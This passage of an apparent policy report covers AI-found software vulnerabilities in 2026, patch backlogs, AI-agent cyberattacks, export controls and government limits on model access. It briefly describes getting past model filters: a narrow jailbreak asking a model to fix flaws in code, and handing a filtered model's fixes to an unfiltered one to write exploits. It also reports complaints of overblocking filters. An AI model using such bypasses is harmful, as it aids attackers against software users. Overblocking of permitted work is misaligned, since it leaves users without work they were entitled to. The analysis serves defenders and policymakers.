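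Some operations might replace something worse, as a cyberattack on a factory can replace an air strike. Others would happen only because the weapon seemed safe. No data show which group is larger, and secrecy makes the question hard to study.

Verifying an implant could also give officials false confidence. Researchers at the security company ESET oppose even well-meant malware because its effects are hard to predict and its users may lose control of it. A proof could address part of the control problem, but it does much less about unpredictable effects, because most of them come from the environment in which the implant runs. Officials who hear that an implant is "proved safe" may not ask what environment the proof assumed.

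Researchers also disagree about how much harm offensive operations cause. In War on the Rocks, Joshua Rovner argued that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences of cyberattacks and that the effects may be temporary. He and the computer scientist Tyler Moore had studied how governments and companies responded to major incidents. Buchanan (2017), in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, rejected the argument as Rovner presented it. If Rovner is right, proved limits would prevent less harm than their supporters hope, but the temptation to use cyber weapons more often would also matter less.

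## Vulnerability reports, patches and attacks in the field

Public data appeared in 2026 on how many flaws AI has found in software that people use, how many of those flaws have been fixed, and whether attackers have become more active. Laboratory tests can't measure any of these. Anthropic and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published counts of flaws and fixes, and in the autumn government agencies described a wave of attacks that used AI. In these data so far, defenders have used AI to find new flaws in code, while the attackers in the official notices have mostly used it to find old mistakes in how organizations run their systems.

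### What the models found

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that the model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. They gave it the latest version of each project and ordinary tools, including debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions. They concentrated on memory errors because these are fairly easy to confirm. Claude sorted the crashes and removed duplicates before people checked the rest. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, an Anthropic employee or an outside researcher validated each of the 500. The figure therefore includes only confirmed flaws, and the number of candidates that failed the check is not public. Carlini and colleagues had begun reporting the flaws and had seen the first patches, but they did not say how many flaws had been reported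 or patched.

In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to the unreleased Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Anthropic did not publish how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. There is some indirect evidence of fixes, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

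Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By May 22 the model had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real, but only 1,094 (62% of those examined) as serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

### Where the funnel narrows

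Anthropic's public dashboard counts flaws of every severity in open-source software. The table compares Anthropic's first version with Anthropic's update of November 2.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
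| Reported to maintainers without review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November column covers all Claude models and the May column only Mythos Preview, so part of the growth comes from counting more.

Few of the November candidates have been patched. For every 1,000 candidates, outside firms have reviewed 168 and confirmed 158. Anthropic has sent 134 to maintainers, 49 after a review and 85 without one. Maintainers have acknowledged 96 and patched 17.

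The firms rejected as false only about 6% of the candidates they reviewed, although the rate may be higher among those they have not reached, since Anthropic gives priority to the serious ones. The numbers fall mainly at the steps that require people to act. Only 13% of candidates have reached a maintainer, and maintainers have patched only 12% of the flaws reported to them.

Some of the delay occurs before maintainers receive reports. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic acknowledges that it holds many confirmed bugs that it and its partners have lacked the capacity to report.

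Between the two dates, Anthropic sent about 149 new reports a week and maintainers patched about 23. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them. This estimate is too high because some reports are wrong, some describe bugs that maintainers will reasonably leave alone, and Anthropic misses some unannounced patches. Many reports were also recent. The share of reports with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12% over the period.

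Maintainers acknowledged 91% of reports in May and 71% in November. One possible reason is that in May Anthropic sent unreviewed reports only to maintainers who had asked for them, but by November it was also sending them unrequested. The number of projects also rose, from 281 in May (Openwall, 2026) to 680 in November. Several maintainers had already told Anthropic in May that they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

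Anthropic wrote in May that a serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only bugs that already had a patch, since there were only 75 patches for 530 reports. If a maintainer fixes one bug in two weeks and ignores nine others, the average is still two weeks.

Owners still have to install the 17 patches. At the historical pace in Lohn and Jackson's model, half of machines have a patch installed within 100 days. After 100 days, a machine that ran all of this software would have, on average, eight or nine of the 17 fixes.

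Companies that fix their own code avoid much of this. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 700 a week. Anthropic did not break these down by severity, so they may have been easier to fix. But the gap between this rate and the 23 a week for open-source software fits Anthropic's explanation that open-source repairs depend on volunteers and on coordination between strangers.

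### Firefox as a well-staffed case

Mozilla receives the vulnerability reports for Firefox, writes the patches and ships the browser. Its engineers fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month through 2025. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, they fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026 and 423 in April.

Of the 423 April bugs, 271 were found by Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41. Mozilla found the other 111 internally, and attributes roughly a third each to Mythos Preview (fixed in other releases), other AI models, and techniques such as fuzzing. Even if none of the outsiders used AI, AI models found about four in five of the bugs.

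Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. The team gives a high rating to certain kinds of memory error because it assumes that an attacker could exploit them with enough effort, so these ratings are not counts of exploits. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually needs more than one bug. Mozilla chose not to work out which bugs were exploitable so that it could spend the time fixing more of them and avoid the risk of dismissing a dangerous one.

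More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, while others tested fixes, sorted reports and managed releases. Mozilla also built its own system for running the models on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. Few open-source projects could do either, so Firefox is better evidence of what a well-funded defender can achieve than of what typical maintainers will.

Firefox's technical chief, Bobby Holley, calls the defects "finite" in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* and expects defenders to find them all. Rescorla asked in 2004 whether finding bugs depletes the supply, and the Firefox data don't yet settle that question in Holley's favor. Opus 4.6 had found 22 bugs for Firefox 148, and Mythos Preview then found 12 times as many. If few bugs remained, each new model would not normally find more than the last. The engineers also write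 that there are more bugs to find. Holley's claim would have stronger support if a better model searched the same code and found little.

Some years before 2026, outside researchers found several ways to escape Firefox's sandbox by the same general method. Mozilla changed the design to block the method instead of fixing each case. Like a proof, this change removed a whole class of attacks. Mozilla's logs from 2026 contain many attempts by AI models to use the method, and all of them failed.

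### Checking the counts

Anthropic has an interest in reporting large numbers, and outsiders can check only some of them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding details.

Anthropic's partial answer is a ledger of cryptographic fingerprints. Before it reveals a flaw, it publishes a short code computed from the full description. When the description becomes public, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic has not altered the text. The ledger had 7,349 entries in November, about a fifth of the number of candidates, and the other candidates have no public record. An entry can show that Anthropic held a finding by a certain date, but not that the finding was dangerous.

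*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) is an audit of the ledger after about five months, written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The dashboard counted 421 flaws as patched, but the ledger marked only 202 as fixed. The ledger also had more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones, which led Garrity to doubt Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real.

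A withdrawal is not always an admission of error. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also withdraws an entry when it edits the description, because the edit produces a new code. But Garrity was right that the totals needed correcting. By November, Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings were duplicates, and three of its totals fell as a result.

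Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In May, Anthropic's own reviewers had agreed with Claude on 62% of serious flaws, which also suggests that Claude overrates severity. Readers should probably subtract about 40% from any count of serious flaws based on the model's rating.

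Results also vary between projects. Garrity cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, who received five findings from Mythos. Three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Five reports are too few to disprove a rate based on thousands, though curl's long history of testing may have left fewer real flaws to find.

In 18 cases, maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it to them, evidently because someone else had also found it. Attackers can find such flaws independently too, so a confirmed flaw may not stay secret if it goes unreported for months.

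### Attacks since the autumn

On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, affecting organizations in several sectors. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which let AI agents carry out the steps of a break-in and were built for security teams to test their own defenses.

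The NCSC stressed that the attacks were ordinary. None of the weaknesses was new, and the tools gave attackers nothing that a typical intruder could not already get. The advantage of agents was that they work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little, especially with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Some attacks caused downtime and others gave intruders a foothold for later use, according to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026).

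The US Federal Bureau of Investigation described similar campaigns on December 5. Its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says they began by October and lists targets in several critical sectors, including government and law enforcement. (The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order.) Much of the reported activity consists of mapping what an organization exposes to the internet and trying passwords. The agents then combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain control.

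Both agencies single out ARTEX, an open-source testing tool that dates from July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News, adds that people still choose the targets and supervise the agents. It also relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November; 7,596 of them first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub removed the tool in October. The count includes some panels that belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but omits panels that attackers hide.

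Few of the official accounts include numbers. The FBI named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*), and the US cybersecurity agency CISA described the attacks it had responded to only as "numerous". ThreatRoundup reports that Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks involving AI agents, and that the security company CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to an October campaign against more than 200 organizations.

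AI companies can see some attacks that governments can't, because attackers use their models. Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent* summarizes an Anthropic report on disrupting a spying operation in which AI agents mapped the targets, exploited vulnerabilities, moved between machines and analyzed what they found. AI companies can't see attacks by people who run an open model on their own computers, so company reports will probably cover a shrinking share of attacks that use AI.

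The UK's statements in November seem at first to contradict each other, but they probably concern different things. Three weeks before the notice, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were uncovering vulnerabilities at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. A criminal who uses an agent to find a forgotten password adds to the number of AI-assisted attacks without exploiting any newly found flaw in code. It is also possible, though less likely, that the attack figures changed quickly between the two statements.

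### No public case of symbolic execution or proof tools

Judging by these official accounts, attackers have used language models together with ordinary hacking software. The FBI's technical description covers scripts for examining login systems and testing passwords, and the NCSC's covers AI agents that run common security tools. None of the accounts describes attackers using symbolic execution, a constraint solver or a proof assistant.

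This is to be expected given the weaknesses involved. The agent only has to find an unprotected administration page or a leaked key, which requires no code analysis. An intruder who can get in with an old password does not need symbolic execution or a proof tool.

The absence is weaker evidence about more capable attackers. Someone searching for new flaws would run a symbolic execution engine on their own computers, long before the attack, and the victim would see only the resulting input, which would not show whether a person, a fuzzer, a language model or a solver found it. The FBI did examine some of the attackers' own infrastructure, so its description is informative about that group, but not about intelligence agencies, which have the most skill and the least reason to leave their tools on a server that others can inspect.

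### How quickly attacks follow disclosure

In the older data behind Lohn and Jackson's model, about half of the flaws had an exploit by day 50. In May 2025, the UK's NCSC wrote that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. New Zealand's NCSC also tells organizations that AI leaves them less time to patch, and advises them to plan as if someone has already broken in.

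Darktrace, a security company, saw large-scale automated attacks on the React2Shell flaw within days of its disclosure. Attackers compromised one vulnerable cloud machine less than 120 seconds after it went online. The delay of days includes the time attackers took to write and distribute an exploit. The exploit already existed when the cloud machine went online, so the 120 seconds show how constantly attackers were scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. The 120-second figure matters more to an owner who sets up a new server from an old template.

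Jones (2026), also at Darktrace, argues that exploitation often begins before a flaw has a public identifier or advisory. Fast patching doesn't help at first in such cases, because there is no patch to install.

The average time from disclosure to exploitation is easy to misread. Suppose attackers exploit four flaws 2, 5, 40 and 90 days after disclosure, an average of about 34 days. If investigators then learn that attackers had used a fifth flaw 60 days before its disclosure, the average falls to about 15 days, although attackers were no faster with the other four. The average for recently disclosed flaws would also look short even if attackers had not sped up, because it leaves out attacks that have yet to happen. For flaws disclosed a month ago, it can include only attacks that came within a month.

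Lee's controlled test on Firefox's published fixes found that the delay can be very short for an attacker who tries, but the field data don't yet show how often attackers try.

### Late patching and abandoned software

The organizations in the official warnings could have fixed most of their vulnerabilities long ago. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, attributed the danger to weaknesses that organizations had tolerated for too long and that AI now lets attackers find at scale. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. In Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*, Horne predicts that by 2028 hackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in legacy technology at scale.

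Obscurity used to protect many of these organizations. A small water company with an outdated server was at risk, but skilled intruders had better uses for their time. The NCSC notes that an agent can find in minutes an exposed system that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Suppose that checking one organization takes a person two hours and that one in 50 has a usable weakness. Each success then takes about 100 hours of skilled work. An agent that does the same checks for a few dollars makes even poor targets worth trying, though their security hasn't changed.

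Patching alone would not protect organizations, because many of the weaknesses are configuration mistakes with no patch to install. The FBI advises organizations to list every system that faces the internet, including old services, supplier portals and applications that individual departments set up. It suggests starting with weaknesses on a path to critical systems, rather than fixing flaws in order of severity. It also recommends automating the first response to an intrusion, such as cutting off a stolen account, because AI agents move faster than staff can.

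Unmaintained software is in a worse position because no one will write the patch. Anthropic had no acknowledgment for 1,452 of its 5,087 reports in November. Some of those maintainers were probably busy, and others may have left their projects. By convention, a finder publishes a flaw 90 days after discovering it, whether or not a patch exists. The deadline puts pressure on an active vendor, but when a project is abandoned, attackers learn of a flaw that users can remove only by replacing the software. Carlini and colleagues already doubted in February that 90-day windows would survive the volume of AI-found flaws.

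AI could also write the missing patches, as Claude did for some of the 123 libraries in Anthropic's proof project. Someone would still have to check each patch, publish it under a name that users trust, and persuade them to switch to it.

### More attacks, or more attacks noticed

Nobody can yet measure AI's effect from these data, because detection changed at the same time as the attacks did. The NCSC describes current agent attacks as noisy and therefore easy to spot, and ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in a victim's logs. On November 13 the FBI published a guide to recognizing ARTEX. More organizations would then have known what to look for, and reports would have risen even if attacks had not. But the count would also miss careful attackers who remove the identifying marks.

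AI-assisted attacks can also rise sharply while the total number of attacks barely changes. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks in one month involve AI, and 60 of 110 do a few months later. AI-assisted attacks have grown sixfold but total attacks by only 10%, because most of the attackers now using AI used to work by hand. The UK and US notices do not include the totals needed to distinguish this from a surge in attacks overall.

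Other causes contributed as well. Horne attributes three-quarters of the past year's attacks on critical UK infrastructure to hostile states, whose activity depends on politics as much as on tools. Skinner notes that officials attributed most of the outages at Microsoft platforms and US federal agencies in the weeks before the FBI's warning to technical problems rather than attacks.

Similarly, vulnerability counts show that defenders are finding and fixing more flaws, but not what share of the flaws is left. Epoch AI examined the vulnerabilities published by 21 large organizations, chosen to exclude unreliable reports, and found a spike in serious ones. It considers easier discovery almost certainly part of the reason, but not necessarily all of it. Horne points to the same trend and adds that the Linux kernel project patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in one month.

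Decoy machines would help show whether attacks are increasing. A decoy records every attempt to break into it, so if identical decoys recorded more attacks from one year to the next, better detection could not explain the increase. To attribute the increase to AI, researchers would still have to identify the tool behind each attempt, and the NCSC warns that future tools may be built for stealth.

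## Governance options and the record of past controls

Governments tried to restrict hacking tools long before AI could operate them. Their main attempt was a change to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which about 40 countries agree on a list of weapons and related technology and license exports of those items under their own laws.

### Export rules for intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added "intrusion software" to their export control list, a change that began as a human rights measure. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, the Arab Spring revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with Western software. Human rights groups sued a French company over equipment it had supplied to Libya, and Privacy International and other groups pressed the British government to restrict such sales.

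The members defined intrusion software, roughly, as software designed to evade monitoring or defeat a computer's protections and then extract data or make a program follow outside instructions. In the running example, the definition would cover an exploit that takes control of the program, but probably not a 65-byte message that only crashes it. The members restricted the systems that generate, deliver or control intrusion software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, apparently because researchers need to send each other samples of malicious code.

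Researchers objected that the control was still too broad because ordinary software uses some of the same techniques. Read literally, the entry for systems that generate intrusion software also described academic work such as the 2011 automatic exploit generator.

The most damaging objection concerned private reports of flaws. In 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a version of the rules that covered "proprietary research" on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Export controls generally exempt published research, but companies often tell only a client or the software's maker about a flaw. The proposal might therefore have required a license to report a flaw privately to a foreign company but not to post it online, even though private reporting is more careful.

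CyberScoop wrote that the proposed US version would have outlawed much of the security industry's everyday business. In joint comments with other groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties organization, documented the abuses that had prompted the rules and supported their original aim (EFF, 2015). It warned, however, that the proposal would also affect research and testing tools, and recommended ways to narrow it.

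Commerce did not put the 2015 proposal into force, and US negotiators went back to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Any change needed the consent of all 41 countries. According to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity industry remains concerned over Wassenaar Arrangement*, a year of talks produced only minor changes of wording. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to incidents. BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs US export controls, wrote these exemptions into an interim rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the members first agreed to the controls.

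The US rule on exports of cybersecurity items took effect on March 7, 2022, according to *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised*. It lets exporters send listed items to most destinations without a license, except in certain circumstances. But the law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls this license exception "highly fact-specific" and useful for only a narrow subset of exports.

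The rules can slow companies that sell spyware from member countries and apply for licenses. They do not restrain criminals, who do not apply for licenses, or anyone who uses a tool that is already public. For example, GitHub's removal of the ARTEX attack tool did not stop its spread.

The burden on researchers is well documented because the people who expected to bear it wrote detailed comments. It is much less clear whether the rules kept spyware from any repressive government. After the first attempt, the negotiators stopped relying only on what a tool is and began to consider the exporter's purpose. Officials can ask a company about its purpose before a sale, but not a person downloading a program.

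### Restricted and vetted access to models

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can decide who uses it and monitor what they do. Anthropic restricted access in this way when it offered Mythos Preview to the Project Glasswing partners instead of the public. By June 2026 it had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. SecurityBrief reports that Fable 5 was for general use, with filters against dangerous cybersecurity requests, and that only a limited group of trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive work.

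OpenAI planned a broad release of GPT-6 Astra but similarly limited its strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Filters are the part of this system that most users encounter. People try to get around them with jailbreaks, which make a model ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that thousands of hours of testing had produced no jailbreak that broadly unlocked Fable 5's cyber abilities, but it expected someone to find one eventually. It planned to make broad jailbreaks difficult to develop and to catch the rest through monitoring, for which it began keeping customer data for 30 days.

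OpenAI's filters stopped GPT-5.5 completely in ExploitGym. This is good evidence that filters can block ordinary requests, but weaker evidence that they can stop people who disguise what they want. Attackers can also avoid filters by using open models.

Many of Fable 5's users complained that its filters blocked too much, and the retention policy takes away some of their privacy. Vetted access also favors organizations that a company already knows and that have staff to use a strong model. A rural water utility is unlikely to get access, though it benefits if the makers of its software do.

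### The US government's actions of June 2026

In June the US government began to influence who could use the strongest models, first by invitation and then by order.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 2 | President Trump orders agencies to design a voluntary review of new models |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a license for foreign access to Mythos and Fable; Anthropic turns off both models for everyone |
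| June 26 | Commerce exempts certain trusted partners for Mythos 5; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 to partners at the government's request |
| June 30 | Anthropic announces that Commerce has lifted the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes the review framework but does not publish it |

In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump asked for a framework in which developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the US National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Trump specified that this part of the order did not authorize mandatory licensing.

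Ten days later Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans who were using them to defend their own systems.

The letter did not explain the concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. SecurityBrief reported that in Anthropic's later tests, every model tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the 19 days without Fable 5 denied attackers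 very little. But Anthropic had a stake in the matter, and outsiders could not compare its account with the government's evidence.

The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology and its power to stop goods reaching foreign military intelligence. Neither ground is the entry on intrusion software, which fits a general-purpose model poorly because Wassenaar's members wrote it for systems specially designed to produce or run such software.

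Commerce had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet was not an export. In June it treated remote use of a model as an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote use, and this suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

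Commerce withdrew the controls after Anthropic trained a new filter to block the behavior in the demonstration. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Secretary Howard Lutnick attributing the decision to a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* shows that access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly, first to a set of US organizations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over other members of Glasswing, including the foreign ones. Leaving out foreign defenders also harms people in the US, because a flaw in widely used software affects every country.

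Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI liked case-by-case decisions about model releases. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that both were pressing the administration for a written review process. Anthropic wanted a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent procedure. OpenAI accepted the limited preview of GPT-5.6 but did not want government control of access to become the long-term default.

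The framework that followed is unpublished. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". That is hard to dispute after June, since a company that declines now knows what Commerce may do. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether a company may still share a model with another government. The last question matters for security because the UK's AI Security Institute has done some of the most useful public testing. Secrecy is hardest on developers who were not part of the negotiations, since they can't tell whether the framework applies to them.

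### Why a rule can hardly separate proving from finding

The June dispute centered on a request to read some code and fix what is wrong with it. Maintainers make this request every day, but it is also a good way for an intruder to get a list of flaws.

Formal verification has the same problem, because attackers and defenders use solvers to run the same check for flaws in code. No rule can allow the check only for code without flaws, because people run it to find out whether there are any. Proof assistants are no easier to regulate, since a failed proof can also point to a flaw.

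Unlike a prover, a fuzzer finds flaws but cannot prove that a program is correct, so a government could in theory restrict fuzzers without restricting provers. That would deprive open-source projects of the tool they use most, while attackers could still use language models to find flaws by reading code.

The line is easier to draw later, at the step from a flaw to a working exploit. Wassenaar's definition draws it roughly there, as did the OpenAI filter that ExploitGym tested. Defenders also use exploits, to check repairs and to decide which flaws to fix first. But Mozilla fixed its bugs without working out which ones were exploitable, so a well-staffed defender can do without exploits, while an attacker needs them. Restricting exploits would hurt understaffed maintainers more, because they can't fix everything and need a way to set priorities.

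Even this line is blurry, because a published fix can be enough to build an exploit from, as GLM-5.3 showed with Firefox's fixes. An attacker could have a filtered model find and fix the flaw, then give the result to an unfiltered model to write the exploit.

The remaining approach is to vet the sender instead of the request. Anyone may study open-source code, so a company cannot tell from a request whether the sender maintains the code, uses it or wants to attack its users. Companies can check identities and employers, but they will have the most trouble vetting independent researchers, who often have no formal connection to the software they examine. The 2015 export proposal would also have hurt these researchers.

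### Deadlines and government rules for flaws

The usual 90-day deadline for publishing a flaw is based on the assumption that a maintainer who tries can finish a patch in time, but the volume of reports produced with AI has made that assumption less reliable.

If Anthropic sent its reports at a steady pace after May, about 3,200 of the 5,087 were more than 90 days old by November 2, 2026. Even if all 629 known patches were for those older reports, a strict 90-day deadline would have made about 2,500 flaws public with no known fix. Some of those reports are duplicates or mistakes, but even half as many flaws would give attackers a large supply. Without a deadline, though, users would not know that they were at risk, and other people may find the same flaws in the meantime.

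A longer deadline for volunteers and a shorter one for large companies would match the deadline to the maintainer's capacity. This would not help with abandoned projects, but a finder can publicly warn users to stop using the software without publishing the input that triggers the flaw. A capable model may still be able to find the flaw from the warning.

US agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw to the vendor or keep it for their own operations. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers the process tilted toward secrecy. Since 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to a government ministry within 48 hours, so the state can learn of a flaw before any user has a patch.

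The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. At the rate in the older stockpile study, an agency with 100 flaws could expect others to discover about six in a year. Nobody has measured the new rate, but if common AI tools made independent discovery five times as likely, others would find 28 or 29, and the agency would leave its own citizens exposed to many more attacks for the same intelligence.

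### The withheld methods of December 2026

The largest case of withholding so far involves mathematics rather than a program. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist future quantum computers.

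Anthropic had made the opposite choice in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened form of a common cipher. No system in use depended on either, so publishing the attacks put nobody at risk. The difference between the two cases supports a sensible rule of publishing a method freely when no deployed system relies on what it breaks.

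Secrecy about a weakness in cryptography harms defenders less than secrecy about an ordinary software flaw. A programmer has to know which buffer check is wrong to repair it, but organizations can replace old cryptography with the new standards without knowing its flaw. The NSA has told operators of classified systems to speed up that replacement, and Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own deadline for it forward by years, to the first half of 2027.

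Secrecy still has drawbacks, one being that organizations don't know which systems to change first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that the lack of detail left room for increasingly dire rumors, including fears that banking would be unsafe within weeks. As Soghoian understands it, the experts best placed to correct these rumors had promised to keep quiet. He worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline. He also notes that outsiders were trying to work out the affected algorithms from the wording of official advice, so an attacker could do the same.

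Secrecy also makes the claims hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results (2026)* points out that when an attack runs in a few hours, anyone can confirm it by running the code. Smaller improvements are harder to confirm. A machine-checked proof can help if experts agree that the theorem states the right thing. But a proof that an attack works generally reveals the attack, so the finders can only use it to convince people they trust with the method.

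The government may want controls that go beyond withholding methods. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story citing two unnamed people, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request. It adds that the agency had proposed requiring security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. According to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, the NSA pushed back on reports that it had asked for a pause.

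If the clearance proposal went ahead, it would burden foreign researchers most. Geo News cites a source who said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, leaving them unable to read it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the government was right to decide who sees such findings. Industry figures and independent experts told Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, that research controls would damage national security. The main reason, according to Castro (2026) in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, is that others can find the weaknesses whether or not Americans look for them.

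### How long a restriction lasts

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". There is a precedent from the 1990s, when the US government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually failed. The joint statement also says that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

Controls on models have delayed wider access to their capabilities by months. By a rough estimate, the April restriction on Mythos Preview kept its level of exploit writing out of general reach for seven months, until agents running GLM-5.3 matched its ExploitGym total in November. The delay was much shorter for finding flaws, because GPT-5.5 was soon comparable and open to anyone.

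No government can recall a model that people have downloaded. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of rulings has left the US federal government a narrow path to regulating open-weight models directly.

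Even a short delay can help, because defenders need time more than permanent secrecy. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" for strengthening defenses. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes that window as a matter of months.

To see how much a delay helps, suppose defenders have a patch ready on its first day, and owners install it either at the historical rate in Lohn and Jackson's model or five times faster.

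| Delay | Machines patched at the historical rate | Machines patched at five times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19% | 65% |
| 100 days | 50% | 97% |
| 200 days | 75% | 99.9% |

At the old installation rate, a one-month head start protects about a fifth of machines, and seven months protects about three quarters. With faster installation, even a month is valuable. The table overstates the protection because defenders must also find the flaws and write the patches before anyone can install them, and some machines never update.

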